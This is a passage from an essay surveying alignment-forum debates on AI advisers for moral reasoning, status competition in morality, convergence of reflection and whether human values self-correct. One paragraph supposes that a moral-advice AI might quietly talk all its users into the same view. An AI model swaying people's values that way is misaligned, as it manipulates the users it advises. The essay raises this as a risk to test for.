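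| Trained supervisors | The training, and the supervisors' restraint | The supervisors can refuse to go along | The supervisors can correct it if they still want to |
| Protecting ordinary users | Enough people keep thinking well | The AIs follow them | People can correct it if they notice |

The two approaches that can still work if corruption is widespread also depend most on getting something right in advance. It would make sense to begin with Christiano's measures, which commit nobody to a final answer, and study the others in the meantime.

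### AI that helps people reason about values

Christiano's idea of AIs that help people clarify what they want has become more practical now that people discuss moral questions with chatbots. In *Chris_Leong's Shortform*, Leong links to part of an early 2025 debate about whether AIs should be wise. One side discusses *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues. The paper's subtitle describes metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as central. An essay also argues tentatively against trying to make AIs wise.

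Developers could let an AI practise on difficult philosophical topics during training, before anyone relies on it. They could also teach it to recognise questions where evidence is scarce and people rely mostly on intuition, and to leave those to people. The people who rate its answers would still influence it. Raters who prize loyalty would produce a different adviser from raters who prize blunt honesty, and millions of users might then absorb the raters' values without knowing where they came from.

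An experimenter could test such an adviser without knowing the right answers to moral questions. Changing "saved" to "die" moved philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points. The experimenter could let people discuss the problem with an AI before they chose, and see whether the gap shrank. A smaller gap would mean that the wording influenced people less, but this might be because the AI had talked everyone into the same view. The experimenter would therefore need to repeat the test with several differently trained AIs. If people's conclusions depended on which AI they spoke to, the AIs would have replaced one arbitrary influence with another.

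### Whether reflection leads anywhere good

All these approaches assume that people who reflect carefully will end up with values worth having. Dai gives a reason to doubt this in *Morality is Scary*, arguing that much of human morality comes from competition for status. In a later comment, Dai added that people tend to ignore this side of morality because talking about status is generally bad for their own status.

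The competition would continue in a virtual world, because Dai's idealised humans would live there together. Suppose they admire whoever is strictest about some rule, and each year the group becomes 2 percent stricter. After a century they would be about seven times as strict as at the start, without any outside manipulation.

Some competitions may have better results than others. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai described LessWrong as a community where people gain status by pointing out that others have not been careful or sceptical enough. He felt its members had been lucky enough to find the one true form of moral progress, but members of many other communities presumably feel the same way about theirs.

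A commenter suggested keeping philosophers honest by setting up 20 groups at random, later picking one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after 30 years. Each group would have a 5 percent chance of influencing anything, so its members would have less reason to use their conclusions to gain power. They could still compete for status among themselves.

If the 20 groups worked separately, they would also show whether reflection converges. If each group were equally likely to reach either of two conclusions, the chance that all 20 would agree would be about 1 in 524,000. Complete agreement would therefore be strong evidence that the result did not depend on accidents within each group, but it would not prove the result right, since the groups might share the same human bias.

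*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether values that are roughly right would correct themselves, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Christiano had argued that corrigibility corrects itself in this way, but it is less clear that values do. A man who wrongly believes that fish feel no pain may want to know the truth, and would change his behaviour if he learned it, but a man who enjoys hurting fish has no similar reason to want different values.

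The discussion of Dai's question suggested a basin that is broad in some directions and very narrow in others, which is consistent with both men's views. People may recover from mistaken beliefs about the world much more easily than from a lack of concern for others. If so, designers should worry most about flaws that an agent would not want to fix.

It may also matter what each generation of agents aims at. If each generation copies the previous one's values with a small random error, the errors accumulate as a random walk, and after 100 generations the typical error is ten times as large as after one. If every generation instead aims at the same fixed target, the typical error stays the same size. One participant therefore argued for building AIs that all defer to the same abstract endpoint of reflection. Carlsmith suspects that the endpoint depends on the process someone chooses for reaching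 it, in which case the advantage disappears.

Carlsmith has also noticed that discussions of AI risk tend to extend distrust to more and more agents, including humans, who might remake the universe to fit the values they would reach on reflection. Another commenter was more relaxed, pointing out that we already leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will decide, and mostly feel good about this, although we have never had a choice. They suggested giving AIs some human-like social and moral drives and accepting whatever the AIs came to want after learning and reflecting.

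The comparison is only partly reassuring, because children inherit much the same nature as their parents, and each generation takes over gradually while the previous one is still there to argue with it. Another commenter was willing to trust a wiser version of himself as long as it stayed within the range of minds that evolution has produced, but expected its judgement to fail beyond that. Carlsmith's galaxy-sized counterpart would be far outside this range, and Dai's idealised humans might be too if they improved themselves for long enough.

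Dai still thinks the solution probably requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy. He was responding to the idea of a "viatopia", a society that may not be ideal but is well placed to become so. He thinks people would need to discover the right way to reflect on questions such as what to value, and it would have to be convincing enough for everyone to agree on it. Another participant understood him to prefer pausing AI development to give people more time to look for this breakthrough.
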